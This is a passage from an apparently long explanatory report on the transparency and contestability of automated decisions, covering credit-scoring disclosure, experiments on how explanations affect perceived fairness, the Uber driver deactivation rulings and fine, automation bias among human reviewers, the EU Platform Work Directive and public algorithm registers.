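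Cofone and Strandburg call for more disclosure when errors fall unevenly, as shown by either of two warning signs. One is an imbalance between types of error, such as many wrongful refusals and few wrongful approvals. The other is a large difference between social groups. Either would create a rebuttable presumption that the institution must disclose more, which it could overcome by justifying the pattern.

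Suppose 900 of the lender's 1,000 applicants would repay, 300 of them under 30 and 600 older. If the lender wrongly refuses 120 of these reliable applicants, 60 from each age group, it refuses 20% of the younger ones and 10% of the older ones. Under the proposal, the lender would have to explain the difference. The reason may be innocent. For example, younger people may be harder to assess because they have shorter credit histories. Cofone and Strandburg treat the pattern as a reason to investigate, not as proof of illegal discrimination. This avoids many arguments about which measure of fairness is right.

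Since a lender never learns which of the people it refused would have repaid, it would have to estimate this by approving a few of them at random, which costs money. In this case there is a cheaper source. The lender accepted people with scores of 600 to 619 until February, so it already knows how many of those borrowers defaulted. It could publish that figure when it announced the new cut-off, and anyone could see how much risk the change was supposed to remove. (The figure would become less useful as economic conditions changed.)

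Gaming is a weak objection to naming the committee, but a somewhat stronger one to the kind of counterfactual that the CJEU favours. Cofone and Strandburg accept that gaming is harmful, because applicants waste effort on it and scores become less informative. An applicant who learns that her card balances must be below 60% of her limits could borrow from a relative for a week, pay down the cards, apply for the loan and then run the balances up again. The lender would wrongly think that she had become a better risk. The lender could prevent most of this by using her average balance over six months.

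Trade secrecy is a stronger objection for a company such as SCHUFA, whose scoring method is a large part of what it sells. If it had to publish every weight, a competitor could quickly copy a method that took years to develop, and companies might invest less in better ones. Cofone and Strandburg accept that disclosure can have this effect, but point out that other firms can also build on what they learn. The procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* resembles their recommendation to vary disclosure by audience, but it works only if the authority or court has the expertise and time to check what it receives. The Vienna court needed an outside expert for a case about one refused phone contract.

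A more basic objection is that a private lender isn't an agent of the public. It works for its owners, who put up the money and bear the losses. Cofone and Strandburg limit their claim to some private contexts, and credit is probably one of them, since people can't easily rent a home or get a phone without it and the law already regulates lenders closely. Even so, their argument better supports a duty to justify suspicious patterns than a duty to publish all committee minutes. A lender that wanted fewer customers for ordinary commercial reasons could say so in one sentence and keep the rest of its plans private.

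## Experiments on what explanations and appeals do for decision subjects

*Contestable Artificial Intelligence* (Alfrink, 2024) describes how Amsterdam uses camera cars to find parked vehicles whose drivers haven't paid. Software reads the number plate, and if nobody pays within five minutes, an inspector looks at four photographs and decides whether to issue a fine. The driver can view the images on a website and object. Someone who was only unloading a van can point to its open doors in the picture.

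That driver may be furious and know nothing about how the software reads plates, but still get the fine cancelled. Another might get a polite letter about how carefully the city checks every case, feel well treated and pay a fine she didn't owe. Feeling fairly treated, understanding a decision and being able to spot or correct an error are separate outcomes. Research teams in Delft and Karlsruhe have run some of the most careful experiments on how explanations affect decision subjects, but they measured only how people felt about a decision.

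### Kim's refused loan

The first Delft experiment appears in a dissertation by Yurrita Semperena (2025), *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*. The researchers recruited 279 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed the answers of the 267 who passed their attention checks. Each participant read about a bank that had refused a loan to someone called Kim. The researchers varied four things at random:

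- Explanation: Kim either got no reasons, or learned how much each fact had counted and what changes would have led to approval.
- Oversight: the software either decided alone, or a bank employee checked cases in which it had low confidence.
- Appeal: Kim had no appeal, could send new information to the original decision-maker, or could ask a different person for a fresh decision based on the old information.
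- Stakes: the loan was for a house or a holiday.

This made 24 versions, with about 11 readers each. (The main comparisons are sturdier than that suggests, because about half of all participants saw an explanation and half didn't.)

Participants then rated their agreement with four statements about "informational fairness", such as whether Kim had received thorough and understandable information. Seven more statements were about "procedural fairness", including whether Kim had a voice and whether the bank could correct its decision. They also answered one question about overall fairness.

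Explanations clearly raised ratings of informational fairness, and either kind of appeal raised ratings of procedural fairness. Human oversight made no detectable difference. In a Bayesian test, the data were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one. The stakes didn't change any of these results.

The finding on oversight might have been different if an employee had closely reviewed every file. An employee who checks only the doubtful cases may never have opened Kim's file, so participants had little reason to give the bank credit for this oversight. In their written comments, 75 participants asked for more human involvement.

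The appeals helped less than the overall scores suggest. On a scale from −3 to 3, average agreement that Kim had a voice or any influence stayed negative:

| Appeal | Kim had a voice | Kim could influence the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| New information, same decision-maker | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| Fresh decision by a different person | −0.65 | −1.30 |

Most of the gain in procedural fairness came from responses to the statement about whether the bank could correct its decision, which is close to asking people whether they had noticed the appeal.

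Participants rated the two kinds of appeal about equally for procedural fairness, although different people had the power to reverse the refusal in each. Participants may not have cared much who held that power. But one appeal kept the same decision-maker, while the other allowed no new facts, so these weaknesses may have cancelled out.

Participants didn't have to explain the refusal, find a mistake in Kim's file or write an appeal. Even when they rated how "understandable" the information was, they were judging how well Kim would understand it, and they may have been wrong. In a preliminary study, 58 people compared five kinds of explanation and picked the ones they thought would best help someone contest a decision. They most often chose a combination of weighted factors and counterfactuals, much like the explanation Kim received. The result is a useful guide to what people want, but the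 researchers didn't test whether this combination would help anyone get a decision overturned.

### Telling people who makes the final decision

A second experiment in the dissertation, first published in 2025, dealt more directly with authority. It concerned software for detecting illegal holiday rentals, based on a system that Amsterdam had proposed. Each of the 223 participants read one of two accounts of who made the final decision. In one, the software flagged a property, and a civil servant used their own judgment to decide whether to send the owner a warning letter. In the other, the software's result triggered the letter.

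The researchers also varied whether the software applied fixed rules or calculated a probability, and whether it used public registers or footage from doorbell and street cameras. Participants rated the decision-maker's ability, benevolence (goodwill towards the people affected) and integrity, and then the fairness of the process.

This time the human made a large difference. Participants thought the civil servant working with software was more capable than software alone and had more goodwill, though both goodwill ratings were negative (−0.49 against −1.68, again on a scale from −3 to 3). Perceived fairness was also about 1.25 points higher with the civil servant, in an analysis the researchers hadn't planned in advance. Neither the type of model nor the source of the data had a clear effect by itself.

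Yurrita Semperena suggests that oversight mattered here because the civil servant made the final decision, whereas Kim's bank employee only checked the software's doubtful decisions. This is plausible, but comparing the two experiments can't prove it, because the second was also set in a city government instead of a bank and used a different questionnaire.

The participants could not check the description of the civil servant's role. In real cases, the institution writes that description. Canada's immigration department states that officers decide visa applications, and UnitedHealth maintains that only physicians refuse care. If a sentence about human judgment raises perceived fairness by more than a point, an institution may get that increase however little time its reviewer spends on a file.

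People also exercise authority at points other than the final decision. For example, someone at the city would have to decide whether doorbell footage could count as evidence, and participants didn't have to say who. Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 21 people who let property to holidaymakers. Most of them thought of human intervention as a person correcting the software at the end, and only a few asked who had designed it. One interviewee pointed out that a citizen wouldn't know whether the city had outsourced the system.

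### How much information people want, and from whom

Jakob Schoeffer's experiments at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology also used refused loans. In *Perceptions of Informational Fairness and Trustworthiness in Automated Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) analysed answers from 397 people, each of whom had received one of four amounts of information. The first group learned only that the company had refused the loan. The second also saw which facts about the applicant the software had considered. The third saw those facts ranked by importance, and the fourth saw the ranked facts and three counterfactuals.

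People rated informational fairness higher when they received more information, and those who gave higher ratings also tended to find the system more trustworthy. But according to Yurrita Semperena's account of the results, merely listing the facts made no difference, so a duty that a lender could meet with such a list may not help either.

The researchers asked whether people felt they had enough information to assess the system, and noted that the answers don't measure its actual fairness.

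The distinction matters in a companion study, *Perceptions of Fairness and Trustworthiness Based on Explanations* by Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl (2022). All 196 participants in the analysis received the same kind of explanation, but half read that a person had made the decision and half that software had. The explanation listed the applicant's gender and marital status among the factors. (Yurrita Semperena left both out of Kim's case because the law protects them.) Average informational fairness was still above the midpoint of a five-point scale, at 3.68 for software and 3.47 for the human. Participants may have disliked the use of gender but appreciated being told about it, so a regulator who saw the 3.68 labeled only as "fairness" could easily misinterpret it.

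The small advantage for software was statistically significant, but the difference in perceived trustworthiness was not. Some participants seem to have thought software was free of emotion. For public decisions, people often prefer a human decision-maker instead. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, build on earlier evidence that people tend to find automated legal decisions less fair than human ones. They tested three scenarios with 4,250 participants and found that giving reasons raised perceived fairness.

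Several teams have found in different settings that giving reasons makes decisions seem fairer, so that finding is fairly solid. The effect of naming a human or a machine as the decision-maker is much less consistent, and it probably depends on the task and on what people imagine the human does.

### How an explanation can make a wrong decision look right

Suppose the bank has mixed up two customers and recorded someone else's missed payment on Kim's file. It writes to Kim that the missed payment lowered Kim's score by 30 points and that Kim would otherwise have got the loan. A participant in an experiment would probably rate this letter as thorough, reasonable and specific to Kim, because the participant can't tell that Kim never missed a payment.

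Kim would know at once. The same letter could therefore raise a stranger's trust in a wrong decision and give the real applicant the means to overturn it. Experiments with a fictional applicant can detect only the increase in trust.

If the letter had only described "a careful assessment of your overall financial position", Kim might have trusted the decision too. Explanations most easily mislead people when their details are reassuring but too vague to check.

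Schöffer (2023), in *On the Interplay of Transparency and Fairness in AI-Informed Decision-Making* (the same researcher, with the German spelling), warns that ill-intentioned designers could use extra information to win people's trust in problematic systems. Good intentions don't remove the problem if an institution chooses its letters by how fair they seem. Suppose a lender correctly refuses 80 people and wrongly refuses 20, and tries three letters. These are invented average fairness ratings out of 5:

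| Letter | The 80 correct refusals | The 20 wrong refusals | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Reassuring general reasons | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| The exact facts on file | 3.5 | 2.0 | 3.2 |

The overall figure for the last letter is

$$0.8 \times 3.5 + 0.2 \times 2.0 = 3.2$$

Only the third letter helps the 20 people discover that something has gone wrong, and its average perceived fairness is lower because they do. A regulator who judged a transparency duty by that average would therefore prefer the reassuring letter. The gap in perceived fairness between the two groups is a more useful measure. Yurrita Semperena similarly calls for "appropriate" perceptions of fairness, which are high when a system really is fair.

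Some evidence suggests that honest disclosure can lower ratings. Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl cite research in which some people thought an algorithm less fair once they understood it, because it didn't match their own idea of fairness. The other Karlsruhe paper cites a study of automated job interviews that suggested withholding certain information from applicants to avoid negative reactions. That may be sound advice for a company that wants contented applicants, but it would be perverse to judge a disclosure duty by such reactions, since they would count in favour of secrecy.

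Perceived fairness still matters. People who feel ignored may not bother to appeal, and an institution that treats people with contempt has done something wrong even if its decision is correct. But a high fairness rating can't show that people understood the decision or could have caught an error in it.

### What hypothetical refusals leave out

Both teams used fictional applicants because people tend to judge a process as fairer when they get what they want from it, which can mask the effect of an explanation. But this meant participants had nothing to lose. Kim's participants spent a median of less than eight minutes on the study and were paid at a rate of $12 an hour, or about $1.50 each. A person who has lost a home purchase may read the same letter much more closely, or may be too upset to take it in.

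The participants also weren't typical of the people lenders turn down. In the larger Karlsruhe study, their average age was about 26 and nearly half were students. Most of those who read about Kim had a university degree. The researchers chose English speakers from richer countries, and attitudes to algorithms vary from place to place.

Experiments probably make people read more than they otherwise would. A few of the 21 people interviewed about holiday rentals said they wouldn't have looked at the information sheet about the software if the interview hadn't required it. Some raised concerns about the software only after reading the sheet. A detailed page behind a link might therefore work well in an experiment but do almost nothing for the public.

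The largest omission concerning authority is that none of these researchers reported how many participants could correctly name who had made the decision. They either told participants who decided or left it out, then measured their attitudes. The theories that Canadian visa applicants trade on Reddit show how far people's beliefs about a decision may stray from the real process, so it would be unwise to assume a disclosure has worked just because people liked it.

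### A study that would ask who decided

An earlier paper, *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, 2023), argues that researchers should study explanations in relation to people's right to contest decisions, and that explanations should also cover why an institution built and deployed a system. A fairly cheap experiment could explore both ideas by making a small but real decision about each participant.

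Researchers could invite people to apply for a follow-up session that pays £10. Software would score the applications against a cut-off of 60 points, which a panel of researchers had raised from 55 that Monday. A records clerk could correct facts but not move the cut-off. A coordinator who could do neither would sign the decision letters.

The study would follow two groups of refused applicants. People in the first group deserve a place but have a planted error on their record, such as "no microphone" when they had said they owned one. Those in the second have accurate records and scores of 55 to 59, so they lost their place because the panel raised the cut-off. Within each group, the researchers would send one of four letters at random:

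- the result alone;
- the result, the facts on record and the points for each;
- the same facts and points, with the coordinator's name and phone number;
- the same facts and points, with what the panel and the clerk each decide and how to reach them.

They would then measure each outcome separately:

| Outcome | What participants do | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling fairly treated | Rate the usual fairness statements | No right answer |
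| Understanding the decision | Predict the results of three invented applicants | Matching the software's results |
| Knowing who decided | Say who chose the cut-off and who can correct a record | The panel and the clerk |
| Correcting an error | Challenge the result within a week, if they wish | Reporting the planted error to the clerk |

The researchers should also count how many people with accurate records report an error, because otherwise a letter that led everyone to report one would look like a success.

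If 30% of people who got one letter could say who decided, and the researchers wanted an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 45% with another, the usual formula gives the number needed for each letter:

$$n \approx 7.84 \times \frac{0.30 \times 0.70 + 0.45 \times 0.55}{(0.45-0.30)^2} \approx 160$$

An experiment with four letters and two groups would need about 1,280 refused applicants. Afterwards the researchers should explain the set-up and pay everyone the £10, which would cost £12,800 on top of the ordinary fee for taking part.

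The letter with the coordinator's name would be the most interesting one because it might well raise the fairness ratings, since people like to have someone to call, while leading more of them to believe that the coordinator had chosen the cut-off. If so, an institution that looked only at the ratings would adopt a letter that misled more people about who had made that choice.

Losing £10 is very different from losing a mortgage, and people read more carefully when they expect a quiz. A lender could check whether the result holds for real applicants by phoning a random sample of those it refused a month later, asking who had set the minimum score for approval, and comparing their answers with its committee's minutes.

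## Uber drivers removed by software

When Uber deactivates a driver's account, the driver stops receiving ride offers and loses their income from Uber. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), concluded that Uber let software make some of these decisions alone between 2018 and 2022. Uber disputes part of that conclusion. Judges in the Canadian visa cases mostly looked at the reasons an officer had written, while the Uber cases dealt more directly with whether people had reviewed the decisions and what those reviewers had done.

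In 2020 a French human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained about Uber to the CNIL, France's data protection regulator, on behalf of 171 drivers. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint covered what Uber told drivers, where it sent their data, and automated decisions to disconnect them. The Dutch regulator took over the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. Meanwhile, a separate group of drivers from Britain and Portugal sued Uber in the Amsterdam courts, and their case produced a ruling first.

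### What Uber told the drivers

The main lawsuit about deactivation involved four drivers. Uber told each of them in a message that it had deactivated their account because of fraudulent activities. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber called the decisions final and ruled out reactivation. Only one of the four messages described what the driver had supposedly done.

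A driver needs that detail to know which records to look for. If the accusation is a needless detour on a particular evening, the driver can look for evidence that the road was closed. If it is accepting trips with no intention of completing them, messages to passengers might help. A driver who is told only "fraud" may not even be able to tell whether Uber has confused two accounts.

The accusation could also harm a driver outside Uber. Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023), a statement by the group that brought the case, quotes an August 2020 email in which Uber warned that it might notify the police. The appeal court thought the allegations could affect a driver's taxi licence. Even a driver who never wanted to work for Uber again would have had good reason to answer the allegations.

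Uber also gave conflicting impressions of who had decided. In its privacy notice at the time, it said it used automated decision-making to deactivate users found to have committed fraud. In court, it said two employees had made the final decision in each case.

### The reviewers in Kraków

Article 22 of the GDPR, which was also at issue in the credit cases, restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. A company that may make such a decision because of a contract or the person's explicit consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

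The article covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so a decision with real human involvement falls outside it. Metikoš (2023) summarises the European guidelines on this point in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the Amsterdam rulings. The involvement must be more than symbolic and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2022) quote another part of the guidelines, under which a decision is not solely automated if a person reviews it and takes other factors into account.

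On paper, Uber's process met this standard. Software called ERAF applied dozens of rules to find possible fraud. Two members of an operational risk team then reviewed the case, and WageIndicator's *March 2021* reports that both had to agree before Uber deactivated the driver. Under internal protocols, they were to consider facts beyond the software's output. In March 2021 the district court accepted that humans had been sufficiently involved.

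(In a separate case in early 2021, the same court ordered Uber to reinstate six drivers because its decisions had been solely automated. That ruling is weak evidence about the reviewers. Uber told reporters that it hadn't known about the case, and according to IAPP it called the ruling a default judgment that was "automatic and not considered".)

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a different view on 4 April 2023. For three of the four drivers, it held that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation that WageIndicator's *April 2023* gives. The accounts of the ruling mention several things that the court looked for and did not find:

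- an explanation of how the reviewers' work had influenced the decision;
- the reviewers' qualifications and level of knowledge;
- any sign that Uber had contacted the driver or asked for his or her side of the story;
- examples or figures of cases in which reviewers had spoken to a temporarily blocked driver and then decided what to do.

The fourth driver lost. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, and the court thought the interview made real human involvement plausible.

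An interview is a fairly modest test, since the interviewer may have decided beforehand. But it lets the driver supply facts that aren't in the software, and it leaves evidence that an outsider can check. Two employees who agree with what they see on a screen may have thought hard about the case, but nobody else can easily tell.

The court found that Uber had failed to prove that the Kraków team did enough, not that the team had done nothing. In *Raja*, one of the visa cases, the applicant lost for lack of evidence that software had caused the officer to overlook anything, whereas in Amsterdam Uber had to show that its staff had influenced the outcome. The Amsterdam approach seems fairer, because the company knows who reviewed the file and can keep records of what they did.

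### An explanation without the threshold

The court issued two other rulings the same day. One concerned six Uber drivers who wanted their data, as well as information about how software matched them with passengers, set their pay and calculated their ratings. The other concerned three drivers for Ola, an Indian rival that used "fraud probability scores" and profiles of drivers' earnings. Most of the drivers' requests for information succeeded.

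Uber and Ola had earlier argued that drivers requesting their data were abusing their right of access to gather evidence and strengthen their bargaining position. Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* reports that the district court rejected this argument because people don't in principle have to justify asking for their own data.

According to Metikoš, the appeal court required the companies to disclose the factors behind a decision and their relative weight "at an aggregated level". The information had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons. The companies could hold back some details to protect trade secrets, but they still had to give an explanation.

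The court held that this right applied only to solely automated decisions, so the driver whom Uber had interviewed had no such right to an explanation of the software's part in the case. Metikoš prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 ordered an explanation even though the decision was not fully automated. People can need an explanation just as much when software played a crucial supporting role.

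The narrow reading also gives a company two reasons to insist that humans made its decisions: it avoids both the restriction in Article 22 and the duty to explain. (The EU court's later SCHUFA ruling reduces this advantage, because a score can itself be a decision if the people who receive it rely on it heavily.)

After it lost, Uber continued to emphasise its reviewers, and by October 2023 it had given two of the drivers more information about the human review but nothing about the automated flags that had triggered it. The district court held that Uber owed €584,000 in penalties (146 days at €4,000 a day) and refused to cap the total. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU, the judge wrote that Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" about its business model.

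*Uber still dragging its feet on algorithmic transparency, Dutch court finds* (2023) describes a third driver, who had received an explanation that the court considered sufficient for the time being. An automated rule had compared how many rides earned the driver a cancellation fee with how many the driver completed in a given period, and flagged the ratio as suspicious. The driver wanted to know what ratio counted as fraud. The judge refused the request, accepting Uber's argument that publishing the limit would make it "childishly easy" to cheat just below it.

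Suppose a driver had collected 30 cancellation fees in a week and completed 20 rides. With the explanation the court approved, the driver could check both numbers and might point out that passengers at one busy pick-up point often didn't show up. But the driver couldn't find out whether 25 fees would have been acceptable.

Stopping there seems reasonable. A driver who knew the exact limit could easily adjust their cancellations without being any more honest, so the limit meets Cofone and Strandburg's conditions for a real risk of gaming. But that risk doesn't justify hiding who chose the limit, when they last changed it, or whether a reviewer may disregard it.

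None of these rulings decided whether the drivers had committed fraud. Three years after being deactivated, the drivers were still arguing about how to find out what they had allegedly done wrong.

### The fine of €824,990,000

The French complaint took longer. It led to a fine of €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, and another of €290 million in July 2024 for sending their data outside the EU. On 21 August 2026 the AP announced a fine of €824,990,000, the second-largest under the GDPR so far.

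The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists two violations: Uber made fully automated decisions that Article 22 prohibits, and it did not tell drivers enough about them. "Drivers were deactivated without warning," said Monique Verdier, the Dutch DPA's deputy chair, in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

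The Amsterdam lawsuit and the fine dealt with different kinds of removal. Uber's replies in the table come partly from Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

| Decision | What a court or regulator found | Uber's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary suspension for suspected fraud | AP: no human took part | Such suspensions were usually brief |
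| Permanent removal for suspected fraud | Appeal court: no proof of real review for three drivers out of four | Staff always reviewed these cases |
| Temporary suspension for low ratings | AP: no human took part | Its policies include human review and a way to dispute suspensions |
| Permanent removal for persistently low ratings | AP: software made some of these decisions | It never automated permanent removals |

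The AP and the appeal court also had different complaints about human review. In the lawsuit, Uber had human reviewers, but the court doubted that they contributed much. According to CNIL, the AP found a "complete absence of human intervention" in the decisions it examined. The fine therefore shows little about how thorough a review has to be. It mainly confirms that a company can't leave the decision to software just because the suspension is short.

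Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to inflate the fare. The two sides may not disagree much about the facts. Uber argues that the suspensions were usually brief. But a driver who clears €140 a day loses €420 in a three-day suspension, and may still owe that week's payment on the car. The AP treated the suspensions as significant because a blocked driver earns nothing through Uber.

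The AP says that software sometimes made the decision to remove drivers permanently for low ratings, and Uber says that it never did. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, reports Uber as saying that it "no longer" removes drivers permanently through automated systems alone, which suggests that it once did. However, that is a reporter's paraphrase, and Sterling reports a flat denial.

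Uber also argues that the fine is disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. About 120,000 people drove for Uber in Europe at the time of the earlier violations, according to *Uber fined €10 million for infringement of privacy regulations*, so this would be roughly one driver in 950. The figure is relevant to the size of the fine, but it covers one year out of five and excludes drivers the software suspended temporarily.

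The small number of cases also weakens any argument that review would have been impractical. At an hour each, one employee could have reviewed all 126 in a little over three weeks.

However, the employee's review could have changed the result only if the employee could ask why passengers had given low ratings, and not just confirm that the driver's average was below the minimum. Passengers might have been punishing the driver for having a foreign accent, or for a route that the software chose, as passengers of the Korean service Shucle could. Without permission to take such reasons into account, the employee would have had formal authority over the driver's account, while the people who set the minimum rating had the effective authority.

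By 8 October 2026, when the European Data Protection Board published its summary, Uber had stopped the violations and appealed the fine, but no court had given a final ruling. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group that helped the French drivers, was preparing a class action for compensation.

Another group is using Article 22 to challenge Uber's everyday decisions. Stichting WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of its claim, argues that software unlawfully decides which drivers are offered rides and what they earn. In a preliminary estimate, economists working for the foundation put the share of drivers in its Dutch data who now earn less per hour at 48%, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. If the claim succeeds, Uber will find it hard to comply by hiring reviewers, because nobody can review each ride offer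 in the few seconds before a driver accepts it.

### How often reviewers catch a wrong recommendation

The guidelines and the appeal ruling suggest that a real reviewer needs information beyond the software's output, time to consider it, the competence to judge it and the power to change the result. Controlled experiments suggest that a reviewer can have most of these and still miss most of the software's mistakes.

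Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The researchers made the suggested category wrong for 12 of the 40 images in the main set. The radiologists could see the whole image and were free to disagree with the suggestion.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
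|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups did about equally well. An employer who checked its reviewers only on ordinary cases could easily conclude that experience made no difference. It made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of those images right. (Some of the images would have been difficult without any suggestion, so the system didn't cause every error.)

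These rates help to show what Uber's rule of two reviewers could achieve. Both had to agree before Uber removed a driver, so an innocent driver would lose the account only if both missed the mistake. If each reviewer independently catches a share $c$ of wrong flags, the share of wrongly flagged drivers who are still removed is

$$(1-c)^2$$

With $c = 0.20$, the inexperienced radiologists' rate, Uber would still remove 64 of every 100 wrongly flagged drivers. With $c = 0.46$, it would remove 29. Reading a mammogram is very different from checking a driver's trips, so these are not estimates for Kraków. The calculation also assumes that the second reviewer doesn't know the first one's decision. If the second usually defers to the first, the rule prevents far fewer wrongful removals.

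More information about the software may not help a reviewer. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Their diagnoses were 73% accurate without AI and about 11 percentage points less accurate when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Image-based explanations of the predictions did not significantly reduce this drop. The result gives some support to the Amsterdam court's interest in whether anyone had spoken to the driver. A reviewer who hears the driver's account of the evening gets new evidence, and not just an explanation of how the software reached a conclusion that may be wrong.

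It also matters when reviewers see an AI system's advice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had people judge fictional defendants with support from a supposed AI system. Incorrect support did more harm when participants saw it before making their own judgment. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Deciding Fast and Slow* that giving people more time could also reduce the influence of an AI system's suggestion.

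Fraud reviewers usually start with the flag, since it is why they received the file. A company could partly reduce the flag's influence by mixing in unflagged accounts and asking reviewers to judge each account before telling them whether it was flagged. It could also plant files of drivers it knew to be innocent and count how many the reviewers cleared. The results would have given the Amsterdam court much better evidence than a protocol that told staff to be thorough.

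Power is the hardest requirement to study in an experiment, because participants risk nothing by disagreeing with the software, while employees may. In an undated job advertisement for account reviewers in Kraków, Uber says they will spend 90% of their time on manual reviews "to surface illegitimate and high-risk activities". Uber wants people who will help to prevent fraud and reduce financial losses, and calls six months' experience of investigations a big plus. The advertisement doesn't show who reviewed the four drivers. But an employee whose job is to find fraud may feel that clearing a driver means having nothing to report, even if the employer would never punish anyone for clearing drivers.

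### What the Platform Work Directive adds

The EU's Platform Work Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2831) deals with several of these problems. It covers companies that organise work through an app or website, such as ride-hailing and food delivery platforms. The European Commission proposed it in December 2021, according to the Council of the EU's *Voorstel voor een richtlijn van het Europees Parlement en de Raad*, and the EU adopted it in October 2024.

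Its main rules on automated management require a platform to do the following:

| Duty | What a driver should get |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Information about the kinds of decisions that software makes or supports, the main factors and their relative importance, and the grounds for suspending or closing an account |
| Human decision | A human being who decides whether to restrict, suspend or close the account |
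| Contact person | Someone with the competence, training and authority to discuss the facts and reasons |
| Written reasons | A statement no later than the day the suspension or removal takes effect |
| Review | A precise written reply within two weeks of asking for one |
| Correction | A corrected decision if the first one infringed the driver's rights, or compensation if correction isn't possible |

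The second duty would forbid even a brief automatic suspension for suspected fraud. The written reasons would have helped the three drivers who learned only that Uber suspected fraud. The duties to disclose and explain apply even when software only supports a decision, so a platform can't avoid them by pointing to a human reviewer. This closes the gap that Metikoš criticised in the Amsterdam rulings.

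The directive is also meant to protect the reviewers. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their systems, and those people must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. A platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing that job. This is valuable because few transparency rules cover what happens to an employee who disagrees with the software. The protection would be harder to use against subtler pressure, such as a target for the number of files reviewed per hour.

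The rules still leave room for nominal review. A platform could formally comply by having a trained employee approve each recommendation in 30 seconds, since the directive sets no minimum time and doesn't require reviewers to judge a case before seeing the flag. Platforms must evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. Those representatives could reasonably ask how many recommendations reviewers overturned and how many planted errors they caught, but the directive doesn't specifically require either figure.

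The driver also may not learn who chose the minimum rating. The disclosures cover the factors in a decision, and the contact person can explain how those factors applied. Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* recommends that companies also state how much decision-making authority their oversight teams have and what training those teams have received. A driver would then know whether the contact person could disregard a low rating or only confirm that it was low.

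The rights to an explanation and review don't apply to self-employed drivers who count as business users under an older EU regulation on online platforms, which has its own rules about giving reasons. Drivers and platforms may well argue about who belongs in that group.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Drivers generally can't enforce it against a private company until their own country has done so. If a country is late, its drivers can still use the GDPR, which gives narrower protection, and the Commission can take the government to court.

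Some national rules are older. Since 2021, Spanish companies have had to tell works councils about the parameters and rules of algorithms that affect working conditions or whether people keep their jobs. This helps employees who have a works council, but self-employed drivers usually don't have one.

Most of the drivers in the Amsterdam deactivation case worked in Britain, where the directive doesn't apply. The newer British safeguards cover only decisions without meaningful human involvement, so a driver whom Uber removed there today might first have to make the same argument about what the reviewers did.

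## Public registers and notices that leave out who decides

The explanations in the credit and driver cases go to people whom a decision has already affected. An algorithm register is a public list of the software an authority uses, and anyone can read it at any time. Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in September 2020. By 2024 an international survey had found 69 active lists of this kind, according to Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*

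A register seems a good place to record who sets a rule and who can change it, because this is usually the same for every applicant and the authority would have to write it down only once.

### One welfare tool in a Dutch register

Caseworkers in one Dutch city use software called Avola to help decide whether someone qualifies for welfare benefits. A private contractor, Bizzomate, developed it. Avola applies fixed rules taken from the legislation, and legal experts check that these rules match the law. The city's register, which lists 18 systems in use and 2 retired ones, labels Avola high-risk.

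To find out how much people could learn from the Avola entry, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, worked with four city employees, two people from the municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations. (They gave the city a fictitious name.)

| Question | What the entry contains | What a reader can't learn from it |
|---|---|---|
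| Who sets the rules? | The articles of law that the software applies | That the city's aldermen commissioned the tool, and approve or reject such tools after hearing about the risks |
| Who may override the software? | A statement that the caseworker has the final say | How much time caseworkers have, and what happens when they disagree with the software |
| Where can someone complain? | The city's complaints procedure and the right to request documents | Who will handle the complaint, and which bodies outside the city could help |
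| Has anyone assessed the risks? | "Yes" for data protection and "Yes" for fundamental rights | Who took part, when they did it and what they found |

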